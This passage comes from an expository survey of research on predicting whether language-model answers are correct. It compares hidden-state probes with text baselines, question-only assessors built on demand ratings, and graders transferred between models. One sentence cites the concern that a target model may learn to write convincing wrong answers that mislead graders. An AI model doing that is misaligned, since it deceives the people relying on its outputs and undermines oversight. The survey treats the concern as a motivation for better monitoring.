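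On multiple choice, the hidden states alone predict correctness better than the whole baseline for both models, and adding them to the baseline clearly helps. In the last row, the baseline also includes the model's full response. This removes about a third of the gain for Llama, which usually explains its choice, but changes little for Qwen, because it usually gives just a letter.

The contrast between the tasks is also partly a ceiling effect, because an AUROC of 0.989 can't rise by more than 0.011. The gains are much more alike when measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. They are about 14% for both models on identifiers, and 16% and 17% on multiple choice when the baseline includes the full response.

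In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on long mathematical reasoning. They sampled 144,000 reasoning traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe, a small transformer that receives hidden states from each step of a trace, has an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The baseline uses eleven features of the text, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how long the sentences are.

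| | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on text features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Boosted trees on text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |

Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC of the boosted trees by 0.034 to 0.041, depending on the model and on how Subhnil and colleagues trained the probe. That gain is similar to those in Li and colleagues' multiple-choice results. A flexible rule helps noticeably here, unlike in most of the comparisons so far. If the study had used only logistic regression, the probe's lead would have been 0.06 to 0.07, and a reader might have credited the hidden states with patterns that boosted trees can find in the text.

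Subhnil and colleagues also removed the linear effects of trace length, difficulty and three other variables from the probe's score. AUROC fell from 0.81 to about 0.73, so these variables explain some, but far from all, of the probe's success.

### When a length rule beats the probes

In the same study, the baseline does better at one task, finding the step at which an incorrect trace goes wrong beyond recovery. To label these steps, Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue each trace several times from many different points. The failing step is the first one after which the success rate of these continuations stays at or below 10%.

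Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through a trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. The length rule uses only this fact. For a trace with L steps, it predicts step

t = round(f × (L − 1)),

where f is a single fraction fitted on other problems. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled one.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the failing step hit 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. On a smaller set of traces, the length rule beat two other probes in every run, one trained on the success rates of the continuations and one on final correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the only probe tested hit 42.9% of the time and the rule 50.3%.

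Finding the failing step is a different task from predicting whether an answer is correct, so this result doesn't cancel the gain of about 0.04. The labels are also noisy because they depend on only 8 or 16 continuations from each point, and sometimes fewer. An average of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two versions, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the failing step. But without the length rule for comparison, a hit rate of 46% would have looked like a success.

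### Comparing answers to the same question

Question difficulty could still explain a clear gain from adding hidden states to a good baseline. The baseline controls only for the difficulty that its features measure. Hidden states may contain a better measure of how hard a question is for this particular model, and adding them would then raise AUROC even if they contained no information about the individual answer.

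Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one four times each, and gets three answers right on the easy question and one right on the hard one. An estimator that uses only the question's difficulty gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.75 and every answer to the hard one 0.25. Across both questions, there are sixteen pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in nine pairs, ties in six, and scores lower in one. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

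Now compare only answers to the same question, as Hayes and colleagues did for Pinocchio. All six of those pairs are ties, so the score is 0.5, no better than guessing. The within-question score is

within-question score = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs from the same question),

with ties counted as half.

The comparison across questions is still useful, because someone deciding which answers to check benefits from knowing which questions are hard, wherever that knowledge comes from. The within-question comparison tests a narrower claim, that hidden states contain information about a particular attempt at a question. It also leaves out every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

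In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran both comparisons. The target model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It solved synthetic logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. The probe used hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens, because a probe with access to the conclusion may just be checking it.

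On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities, so hidden states seemed to add 0.243. But prompt length and the number of reasoning steps a puzzle requires reached 0.686 without hidden states. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and included six facts about each one in the baseline, among them its length, the number of steps and even which option was correct. The table shows results on held-out puzzles.

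| Estimator | AUROC across questions | Within-question score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| Both of the above | 0.734 | 0.69 |
| Word counts from the same text | not reported | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the same text | 0.701 | 0.72 |

Across questions, the gain shrinks to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on how the software breaks ties when it divides the puzzles into groups for cross-validation. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orders.

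When right and wrong answers to the same question are paired, a probe on the hidden states ranks the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline is close to guessing. But a classifier that only counts words and short letter sequences in the same text does just as well. Most of what the probe detects is therefore probably visible in the text, although with so few pairs a modest difference between the probe and this classifier could go unnoticed.

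Kirin also found a likely explanation. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The probe seems to detect early signs of a rushed answer, which also appear in the answer's wording.

These results may not hold on other datasets or models. The probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a closely related version of Ouro. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

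The best within-question evidence for probes comes from factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and measured how often different scores ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one for the same question. A linear probe beat the best of the output scores, which included token probability and P(True), for all three models tested. Its average relative lead was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list.

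Difficulty can't explain this. However, the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores had no training. The study also includes no trained classifier that sees only the text, which could learn that some record labels are far more common than others and prefer them whenever they appear. This omission is important because a text classifier accounted for nearly everything in Kirin's experiment.

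### Predicting refusals and predicting errors

Some things are much easier to predict from hidden states than correctness is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict how three small models would respond to 784 factual questions. The baselines use only the question's words, length and topic, and whether it concerns something well known, obscure or too recent for the training data. The study reports the share of correct predictions instead of AUROC and compares each probe with the best baseline.

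For Qwen3 1.7B, the probe beat the baseline by only 2.4 percentage points at predicting whether the answer would be correct, and it did 2.5 points worse than the baseline on obscure questions. The probe had a larger lead at telling refusals from wrong answers, beating the baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B.

Refusals are easier to predict than correctness because Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the model computes its first word from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Kazei found that the ten tokens the probe's weights favoured most were all forms of "as", so the probe mostly detects an opening that the model is about to write. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model, and there may be no single sign of it in the hidden state.

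For Llama 3.2 3B, though, the hidden states added a great deal. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, its correctness probe beat the best question-based baseline by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3 1.7B. Llama refuses far more often, and the study counts refusals as incorrect, but excluding them only reduced the probe's lead to 21 and 18 points. Kazei suggests the cause is a stage of Llama's training that teaches the model to decline questions it tends to get wrong.

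Kazei's baselines use only the question, which is reasonable because the prediction is made before the answer exists. But they are much weaker than Li and colleagues' baseline, and the large gains over them might shrink if the comparison included the finished answer and its token probabilities.

### Is the information specific to the model?

Another way to control for difficulty is to give the same question to a second model. If the second model's hidden states predict the first model's errors equally well, the probe is probably detecting something about the question.

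In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared a model's own hidden states with another model's as predictors of whether its answers were correct. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and took the hidden states from the end of the question. On full test sets, the other model's hidden states predicted correctness in math as well as the model's own. On factual questions, they did about as well for two of the three models. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that P(IK) contains only a little information about the particular model.

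Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. This overlap could hide a small advantage of using a model's own hidden states, so Ashuach and colleagues also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target model's own hidden states then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in mathematics. The researchers suggest that factual answers depend on what a particular model has memorized.

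The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret because, on these questions, the second model is right exactly when the target model is wrong. Any sign in the second model's hidden states that it will succeed is therefore a sign that the target model will fail. The comparison is good evidence that some of the information is specific to each model, but it exaggerates how much better the target model's own hidden states would be in ordinary use.

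*Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) used a similar control for models that locate objects in images. On items where exactly one of two models erred, a linear probe trained on labelled examples scored 0.57 at identifying which model it was, where 0.5 is chance.

### What a probe offers in practice

A probe needs only one forward pass and no repeated sampling, so even a gain of 0.03 or 0.04 in AUROC is attractive to someone who already runs the model.

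Probes can also estimate correctness early. The code-correctness probe gives its estimate before the model writes any code, so a system could send the task to a stronger model. Kirin's probe needs only 48 tokens, which is early enough to abandon a bad attempt. Sample agreement can't be used at that stage because there are no answers to compare. But a text classifier can give early estimates too, and one did so on Kirin's puzzles without access to activations.

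The early probe adds almost nothing once the answers are complete. Kirin sampled four answers to each puzzle and built a baseline from their agreement, length and token probabilities, together with facts about the question. Adding the early probe changed the area under the risk–coverage curve by only 0.0004. However, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 among answers that agreed with every other usable answer to the same question, where agreement can't separate right from wrong. Unanimous mistakes are the main weakness of sample agreement, so this is a natural place to use a probe, but only 36 of these 1,855 unanimous answers were wrong, too few to make much difference overall.

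A probe can also use the later reasoning. When Kirin's probe received everything up to the line with the final answer, the 70% of answers it scored highest had an accuracy of 92.6%. A baseline that ranked answers by length and token probability reached 88.4% for its top 70%, but this time it had no information about agreement between samples.

Most of these experiments use open-weight models, and almost all of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, partly because outside researchers can't obtain the activations of most commercial models. (The weights of Ouro-RLTT are not public, but one of its developers provided them to Kirin.) The limited evidence on size suggests it may not matter much. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family raised Kazei's gain on PopQA by only 1.4 points, while switching to Llama raised it by about 20. Ashuach and colleagues found the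 same general pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model. We can't infer much from either result about models that are far larger and trained in other ways.

Strong models also make the test harder to run, because they make few mistakes. In Kirin's GSM8K experiment, only 85 of the 1,907 held-out answers were wrong, and the estimated gain of 0.059 had an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. A company that wanted to measure a gain of 0.03 on its best model would need much harder questions or many more labelled answers.

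The text baselines also depend on how much the model writes. Llama's explanations removed a third of the hidden states' apparent gain on multiple choice, and the word-count classifier did well on puzzles where the model wrote out its reasoning. If a model wrote down less of its reasoning, the text would contain fewer clues and hidden states might add more, though none of these studies tests that directly.

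## Can success be predicted from the question alone?

The difficulty of a question is a good predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly, and it is available before the model has written anything, though it also makes it harder for researchers to tell what a probe has detected in a particular answer. An assessor is an estimator that takes only the question and returns the probability that a particular target model will answer it correctly. People find this surprisingly hard. In a 2024 test by Nicholas Carlini, their predictions of whether GPT-4 would succeed were only slightly better than chance.

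The question-only version of APRICOT, P(IK), and the probe that predicted whether code would pass its tests were all assessors. P(IK) and the probe require running the target model on the question, but the assessors below don't run it at all.

Unlike a judge of finished answers, an assessor that sees only the question can predict success before the target model runs. With an assessor for each of several models, a system can send a question to the cheapest model that is likely to get it right, or decline the question if none is. In a 2022 experiment by Lexin Zhou and others, a small language model trained in this way rejected nearly half of the questions that a larger one would have failed. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) add in *PredictaBoard* that a target model may learn to write wrong answers that look convincing, which can't mislead an assessor because it never sees them.

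An assessor that uses only the question gives every answer to that question the same score, so it can't help pick the best of several samples. Giving APRICOT the answer as well as the question raised its AUROC by up to 0.12.

Randomness in the answers also limits an assessor's AUROC. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard question with four answers each, predicting the exact success rates gave an AUROC of only 0.75. If the target model always gave the same answer to the same question, a perfect assessor could reach 1. Most of the target models in the main study below were nearly deterministic in this way, because they always picked the most probable token.

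### Rating what a question demands

Many assessors use the text of the question or an embedding of it, so people can't interpret their features. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces these features with ratings that a person can check. The study was a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the internet, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to read and answer it. A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a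 question with four options.

For each scale, GPT-4o receives the question and a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of each. It then reasons step by step and ends with a whole-number rating. The table shows some of the levels that Zhou and colleagues report for two questions, a simple one about a population and a medical one about a 58-year-old man.

| Scale | Population question | Medical question |
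|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | 4 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 0 | 5 |
| Atypicality | 0 | 3 |
| Volume | 1 | 2 |

The levels are supposed to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level, so level 3 means one in a hundred and level 5 one in ten thousand. Zhou and colleagues didn't calibrate the scales on real people, so these proportions are only a guide for writing the rubrics.

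To check whether people and GPT-4o use the rubrics in the same way, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale. Three people rated each question, then discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. This is reassuring, although the raters had worked on the study and knew what the scales were supposed to measure.

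### From ratings to a probability

The assessor is a random forest that takes the 19 numbers as input. Each target model has its own forest, trained on which questions that model got right. To see how this works, suppose that one tree first asks whether a question needs natural-science knowledge at level 4 or above. The medical question does, and it ends up in a group of 60 training questions, of which the target model got 24 right. The population question ends up in a group of 200, of which the model got 190 right. This tree's estimates are therefore 0.40 and 0.95, and the forest averages such estimates over all its trees. (The group sizes and success rates are invented.)

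In the terms of the earlier table of readable and unreadable estimators, the features have a plain meaning but nobody can follow the rule. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw a separate ability profile from the same ratings and results. For each scale, they:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other scale has a higher level. The medical question counts towards applied science at level 5, but not towards logical reasoning at level 3, because a failure might come from missing medical knowledge.
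2. Calculate the target model's accuracy at each level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these accuracies.
4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability (in practice they use the area under the curve, which is nearly the same).

Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so it should get about half of the questions at level 4.3 right, and more of the easier ones. Unlike accuracy, this figure doesn't depend much on how many hard questions the test includes. The model's accuracy on the questions used for this curve is 62%. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower accuracy to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

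Comparing abilities with demands gives a rough prediction without training a forest. DeepSeek made a 14-billion-parameter model by training a Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1. The resulting model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. A typical grade-school problem from GSM8K has demand levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while an olympiad problem from the harder half of OlymMATH might have 4, 5 and 4.

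One formula that Zhou and colleagues tested converts each difference between ability and demand into a probability with the logistic function, then takes the geometric mean. On these three scales alone, the school problem gets 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.96. The olympiad problem gets 0.62, 0.33 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.48. The model's actual accuracy is 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard olympiad problems, so the formula ranks the two problems correctly but gives the olympiad problem much too high a probability. A version with all 18 scales, a term for guessing and a slightly different kind of mean had an average AUROC of 0.757 over the 15 target models, but an ECE of 0.106.

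The profile can also help explain results that seem puzzling from accuracy alone. The same model scores 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, even though GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA also demands much more knowledge of natural and applied science, and small models are weak there because knowledge in this study depends mostly on model size.

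### Three assessors on the same questions

Zhou and colleagues compared their forest with two opaque assessors. One is also a random forest, but its input is the average of the GloVe vectors for the question's words. GloVe is an older kind of embedding that gives every word a fixed list of numbers. The other assessor is the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

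The test used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, divided into 63 tasks. The 15 target models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and their accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. In the easiest setting, the test questions came from the same tasks as the training questions. In the other two, Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of training. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

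| Test questions | Measure | Forest on demand ratings | Forest on GloVe vectors | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model rank questions about equally well, with the fine-tuned model slightly ahead for ten of the 15 target models. The ratings give better-calibrated probabilities, though recalibration would probably remove much of that difference when the test questions resemble the training questions.

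As with Pinocchio, much of this success could come from recognizing the benchmark. GPT-4o gets 27% of the questions right on a chemistry benchmark and 99% on one about date arithmetic. We calculate from the published accuracies and question counts that using GPT-4o's average accuracy on each benchmark as the prediction for all its questions would give an AUROC of 0.81. The forest on demand ratings and the fine-tuned model both score 0.88, and the GloVe forest scores 0.85. Recognizing the benchmark is enough to choose a model for chemistry or for dates, but it doesn't help much in predicting which chemistry questions the model will get wrong.

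New benchmarks are a better test because the assessor can't have learned the target model's average accuracy on them. On these benchmarks, the demand ratings beat the fine-tuned model for all 15 target models. The GloVe forest does slightly worse than guessing overall, and its AUROC for GPT-4o is only 0.398. An average of word vectors mainly shows a question's topic, and a topic that was easy in the training benchmarks can be hard in a new one.

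On new benchmarks, the ratings' average lead over the fine-tuned model is only 0.02 for the six reasoning models, compared with 0.08 for the nine others. For o1 it is 0.006. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of very hard questions, because the best models succeed fairly often even at level 5. Some of these models have estimated abilities above 5, where there are no questions to confirm the estimates. The problem must be worse for the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than o1, so the scales would need higher levels and harder questions to be of much use for them.

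Replacing the forest with logistic regression makes the rule readable too, but it lowers AUROC by about 0.04, to 0.801 on familiar tasks and 0.710 on new benchmarks. In Chauhan and colleagues' comparison of confidence scores, forests beat logistic regression by only 0.006. Demands probably interact more than confidence scores do. A model that lacks the medical knowledge for a question will fail it however easy the arithmetic is, but logistic regression uses a weighted sum, in which a low demand for arithmetic partly offsets a high demand for knowledge.

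The loss also depends on the target model. On new benchmarks, logistic regression trails the forest by an average of 0.006 for the nine models that don't reason at length and 0.056 for the six that do. For those six, it is also less accurate than the fine-tuned network.

GPT-4o is the easiest target model to predict, whether the ratings come from GPT-4o itself or from DeepSeek-V3 (AUROC 0.876 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings). So the result probably doesn't depend on GPT-4o rating a question as hard when it can't answer it. One possible reason GPT-4o is easier to predict is that Zhou and colleagues discarded the questions on which two judge models disagreed about its answer, about 12% of the total. This probably gave GPT-4o cleaner labels than the other models have.

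### The cost of the ratings

Training the forest for one target model takes about 4 seconds on a laptop processor. Fine-tuning LLaMA takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor, or 270,000 times as long. But the 4 seconds don't include the time GPT-4o first takes to produce 289,944 ratings, each with its own chain of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a fixed set of test questions needs rating only once, and the same ratings then serve every target model. But a new question from a user needs 18 new ratings before the assessor can make a prediction. Each rating can take up to 1,000 tokens, for a total of up to 18,000. In the study, answers were limited to 2,000 tokens for ordinary target models and 16,384 for reasoning models. For a single question and a single target model, it may well take less compute to get the answer and judge that instead. The fine-tuned assessor, by contrast,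 needs only one pass through an 8-billion-parameter network for each new question.

Several cheaper versions of the ratings lose surprisingly little.

| Ratings | AUROC, same tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 features, rated by GPT-4o | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| All 19 features, rated by LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| The six most useful features | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
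| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, for comparison | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

Using only six features cuts the number of ratings by about two thirds and lowers performance on new benchmarks by only 0.005. The six are unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, logical reasoning, abstraction, identifying relevant information, and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. They may not be the right six for other models. For example, volume is among the ten most useful features for the OpenAI and Llama models but not for DeepSeek's.

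On familiar tasks, the small LLaMA model predicts success better when fine-tuned than when it rates questions and a forest makes predictions from its ratings. On new benchmarks, the ratings and forest predict better. Rating questions against a written rubric apparently carries over to unfamiliar material better than patterns learned from the text of the training questions.

The last rating in the table comes from asking GPT-4o how difficult a question is on a scale from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this rating does as well as the fine-tuned network and needs only one short query. The detailed scales score about 0.05 higher and also describe what makes the question difficult. That improvement may not justify 18 times as many queries for someone who only wants to decide where to send a question.

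### How many questions can a user keep?

*PredictaBoard* scores each target model and assessor as a pair, because the assessor's AUROC alone doesn't show how useful the two are together. For example, a model that is always wrong is perfectly predictable but useless. The user chooses the highest error rate they can tolerate, and the score is the share of questions that the pair can accept without exceeding that rate. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region.

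Their illustration compares a system that answers 66% of questions correctly with one that answers only 50% correctly. The weaker system's assessor is much more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.029 against 0.132. At error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, the weaker system is more useful because its user knows which half of the questions to give it.

We can estimate the same measure for GPT-4o from Zhou and colleagues' calibration results on familiar tasks. GPT-4o gets 29% of the questions wrong. The forest gives 35% of the questions a probability above 0.9, and since its probabilities are well calibrated, GPT-4o should get about one in twenty of these wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 keeps 57% of the questions, with an error rate of about 9%. A user who can accept one error in ten could therefore let GPT-4o answer more than half of the questions and send the rest elsewhere, without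 looking at any answers. The share would probably be smaller on a new benchmark, because the forest ranks unfamiliar questions less well.

*PredictaBoard* collects results for 41 target models on MMLU-Pro, the set of difficult exam questions. It provides simple assessors based on question embeddings as a starting point, and other researchers can train their own on one part of MMLU-Pro and test them on another. For 38 of the models, it also includes results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, to test assessors on unfamiliar material. Assessors may not use the target model's answer but may use its activations while it reads the question, so a probe like the one for code correctness could compete.

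All of these assessors need the target model's results on many questions, so each new model has to be tested on many questions too. *100 instances is all you need*, by Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), was an early attempt to avoid this. It trains a single assessor on the results of many earlier models. A new model answers only a small set of reference questions, and the assessor uses its pattern of right and wrong answers, together with the features of a new question, to predict whether the model will succeed.

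A hundred answers are enough to estimate a model's overall accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, but they give a much less precise estimate of its accuracy on particular subjects. If ten of the reference questions are about chemistry, the model's accuracy in chemistry could easily be 30 points higher or lower than its score on those ten. The assessor has to fill such gaps using earlier models' results on similar questions, and the assessor's predictions get worse on kinds of questions that were not in its training data.

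## Does an estimator built for one language model work on another?

The assessor in *100 instances is all you need* still requires each new model to answer a hundred reference questions. An estimator that worked unchanged on a new model would need no labelled answers from it, which would save a lot of work when companies release new models every few months.

### Moving a logistic regression between models

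Pedapati and colleagues tested this with their logistic regressions, whose features measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt changes. They fitted a regression to one model's answers, then used it unchanged to score another model's answers on the same dataset. The table shows the AUROCs for CoQA, where each question comes with a passage.

| Regression fitted to | Llama-2-13b's answers | Flan-UL2's answers | Mistral-7B's answers | GPT-4's answers |
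|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The fair comparison is down each column, between a regression built for another model and the one built for the model being scored. The largest loss in the study is on Flan-UL2's answers, where Llama's regression has an AUROC of 0.79 and Flan-UL2's own has 0.87. Pedapati and colleagues compare along the rows when they write that some regressions do better on other models than on the one they were built for. Mistral's regression does get 0.93 on GPT-4 and only 0.81 on Mistral, but every regression gets at least 0.92 on GPT-4, whose answers are easier to score.

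The loss is much smaller in most transfers. Across 48 transfers between four models on four question-answering datasets, the average loss is 0.019, and only three losses exceed 0.04. The transferred regression beats the target model's best baseline in 45 cases, ties in two and loses in one. A regression fitted to the target model itself leads that baseline by 0.07, and the transferred one keeps most of that lead.

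The regression's exact weights apparently don't matter much. On SQuAD, the regression fitted to Mistral ranks Flan-UL2's answers better than Flan-UL2's own regression does (0.83 against 0.80). On one set of news articles, the regression fitted to BART's summaries scores only 0.57 on BART but 0.77 on Pegasus, the same as Pegasus's own regression. The features hardly work for BART even with the weights fitted to Pegasus.

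Agreement features should transfer between models because they are computed from text alone and so measure the same thing for every model. Agreement should also be a sign of correctness for any model whose mistakes are at least partly random. A model that changes its answer after a paraphrase will often change it after a reordering too, so the features overlap a lot, and many different weightings give nearly the same ranking. A linear probe on hidden states lacks these advantages. The two-thousandth number in one model's hidden state is unrelated to the two-thousandth in another's, and the hidden states may differ in length.

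The probabilities may transfer less well than the ranking, and Pedapati and colleagues report no ECE for the transfers. The invented rule used earlier to explain logistic regression gives a confidence of 0.85 when five answers agree. If a new model repeats its mistakes more often, so that such answers are right only 70% of the time, the rule will be overconfident, though it may still rank the answers well.

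(Pedapati and colleagues do report areas under the accuracy–rejection curve, but some of those for SQuAD contradict the AUROCs. Llama's answers get an area of 0.68 with Llama's own regression and 0.90 with Mistral's, although Mistral's ranks them slightly worse by AUROC.)

### One grader trained on eight models

A fine-tuned grader can learn from several target models at once. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight open models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt gives the target model's name, the question and the full response, and asks whether the response is correct. The confidence is the probability of "yes", much as in Pinocchio.

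Most of the experiments use MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The target models answered in free text, averaging 198 tokens, and a judge model graded the answers with access to the correct ones. The training set has about 10,000 answers from each target model, and the test set has about 3,500. All target models share the same test questions. Otherwise, an estimator could learn the right answer to a question from one model's response and use it to mark another's. A regression with eleven weights is too small to do this.

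Xiao and colleagues also trained a separate grader for each target model. The shared grader's AUROC averages 0.866 over the eight models, compared with 0.825 for the separate graders, and it does better for every model. On TriviaQA, the averages are 0.901 for the shared grader and 0.869 for the separate ones. The shared grader also does better on Spider, where the target models write database queries.

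The harder test uses Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, neither of which was included in the grader's training. The training also included no other models from Phi-3-mini's family.

| | Phi-3-mini: AUROC | ECE | Qwen3-32B: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's own P(True), untrained | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Separate grader, trained on this model | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
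| Shared grader, trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 0.017 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The shared grader, trained without labelled answers from either model, ranks each model's answers at least as well as a grader trained specifically for that model. It also remains well calibrated, likely in part because it can detect some wrong answers and so gives a weaker model lower confidence on average.

Part of the shared grader's advantage comes from more training. It trains on eight times as many answers as each separate grader, and all of these graders went through their data only once. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until further training stopped helping, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.857 to 0.894 with the separate grader and from 0.890 to 0.912 with the shared one, which cut the gap by almost half. A separate grader for Phi-3-mini might therefore catch up with the shared one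 if it trained for longer, but the shared grader would still be more convenient because it needs no data from Phi-3-mini.

To find out what the graders use, Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input and retrained them. These AUROCs are for Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the grader sees | Separate grader | Shared grader |
|---|---|---|
| Question, chosen option and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
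| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

A grader given no input would score 0.5, so the question contributes by far the most. For the shared grader, adding the chosen option raises the score by 0.071, and adding the rest of the response raises it by another 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute the last gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the full response also contains the target model's reasoning, so the grader may be detecting mistakes in that reasoning too.

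They also conclude that the most transferable skill is checking the answer against the grader's own knowledge. Their evidence is that adding the chosen option raises the shared grader's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the separate grader's by 4. But the gains in AUROC are nearly equal, at 0.071 for the shared grader and 0.075 for the separate one. The shared grader's lead in AUROC is largest, at 0.046, when both graders see only the question, so it seems to have learned mainly which questions are hard for language models in general.

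The grader works almost as well without the name of the model that wrote the answer. When Xiao and colleagues removed the name from the version whose only other inputs are the question and the chosen option, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. This helps explain why the grader works on new models, but it also suggests a limit. A much stronger model would answer many of the same questions easily, and an 8-billion-parameter grader often couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on the hard questions. Neither of the two models left out of the grader's training is strong enough to test this.

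### A new dataset for the same grader

Xiao and colleagues also trained the shared grader on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA. The results for Llama 3.1 8B's answers are:

| Grader | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grader, trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Shared grader, trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |

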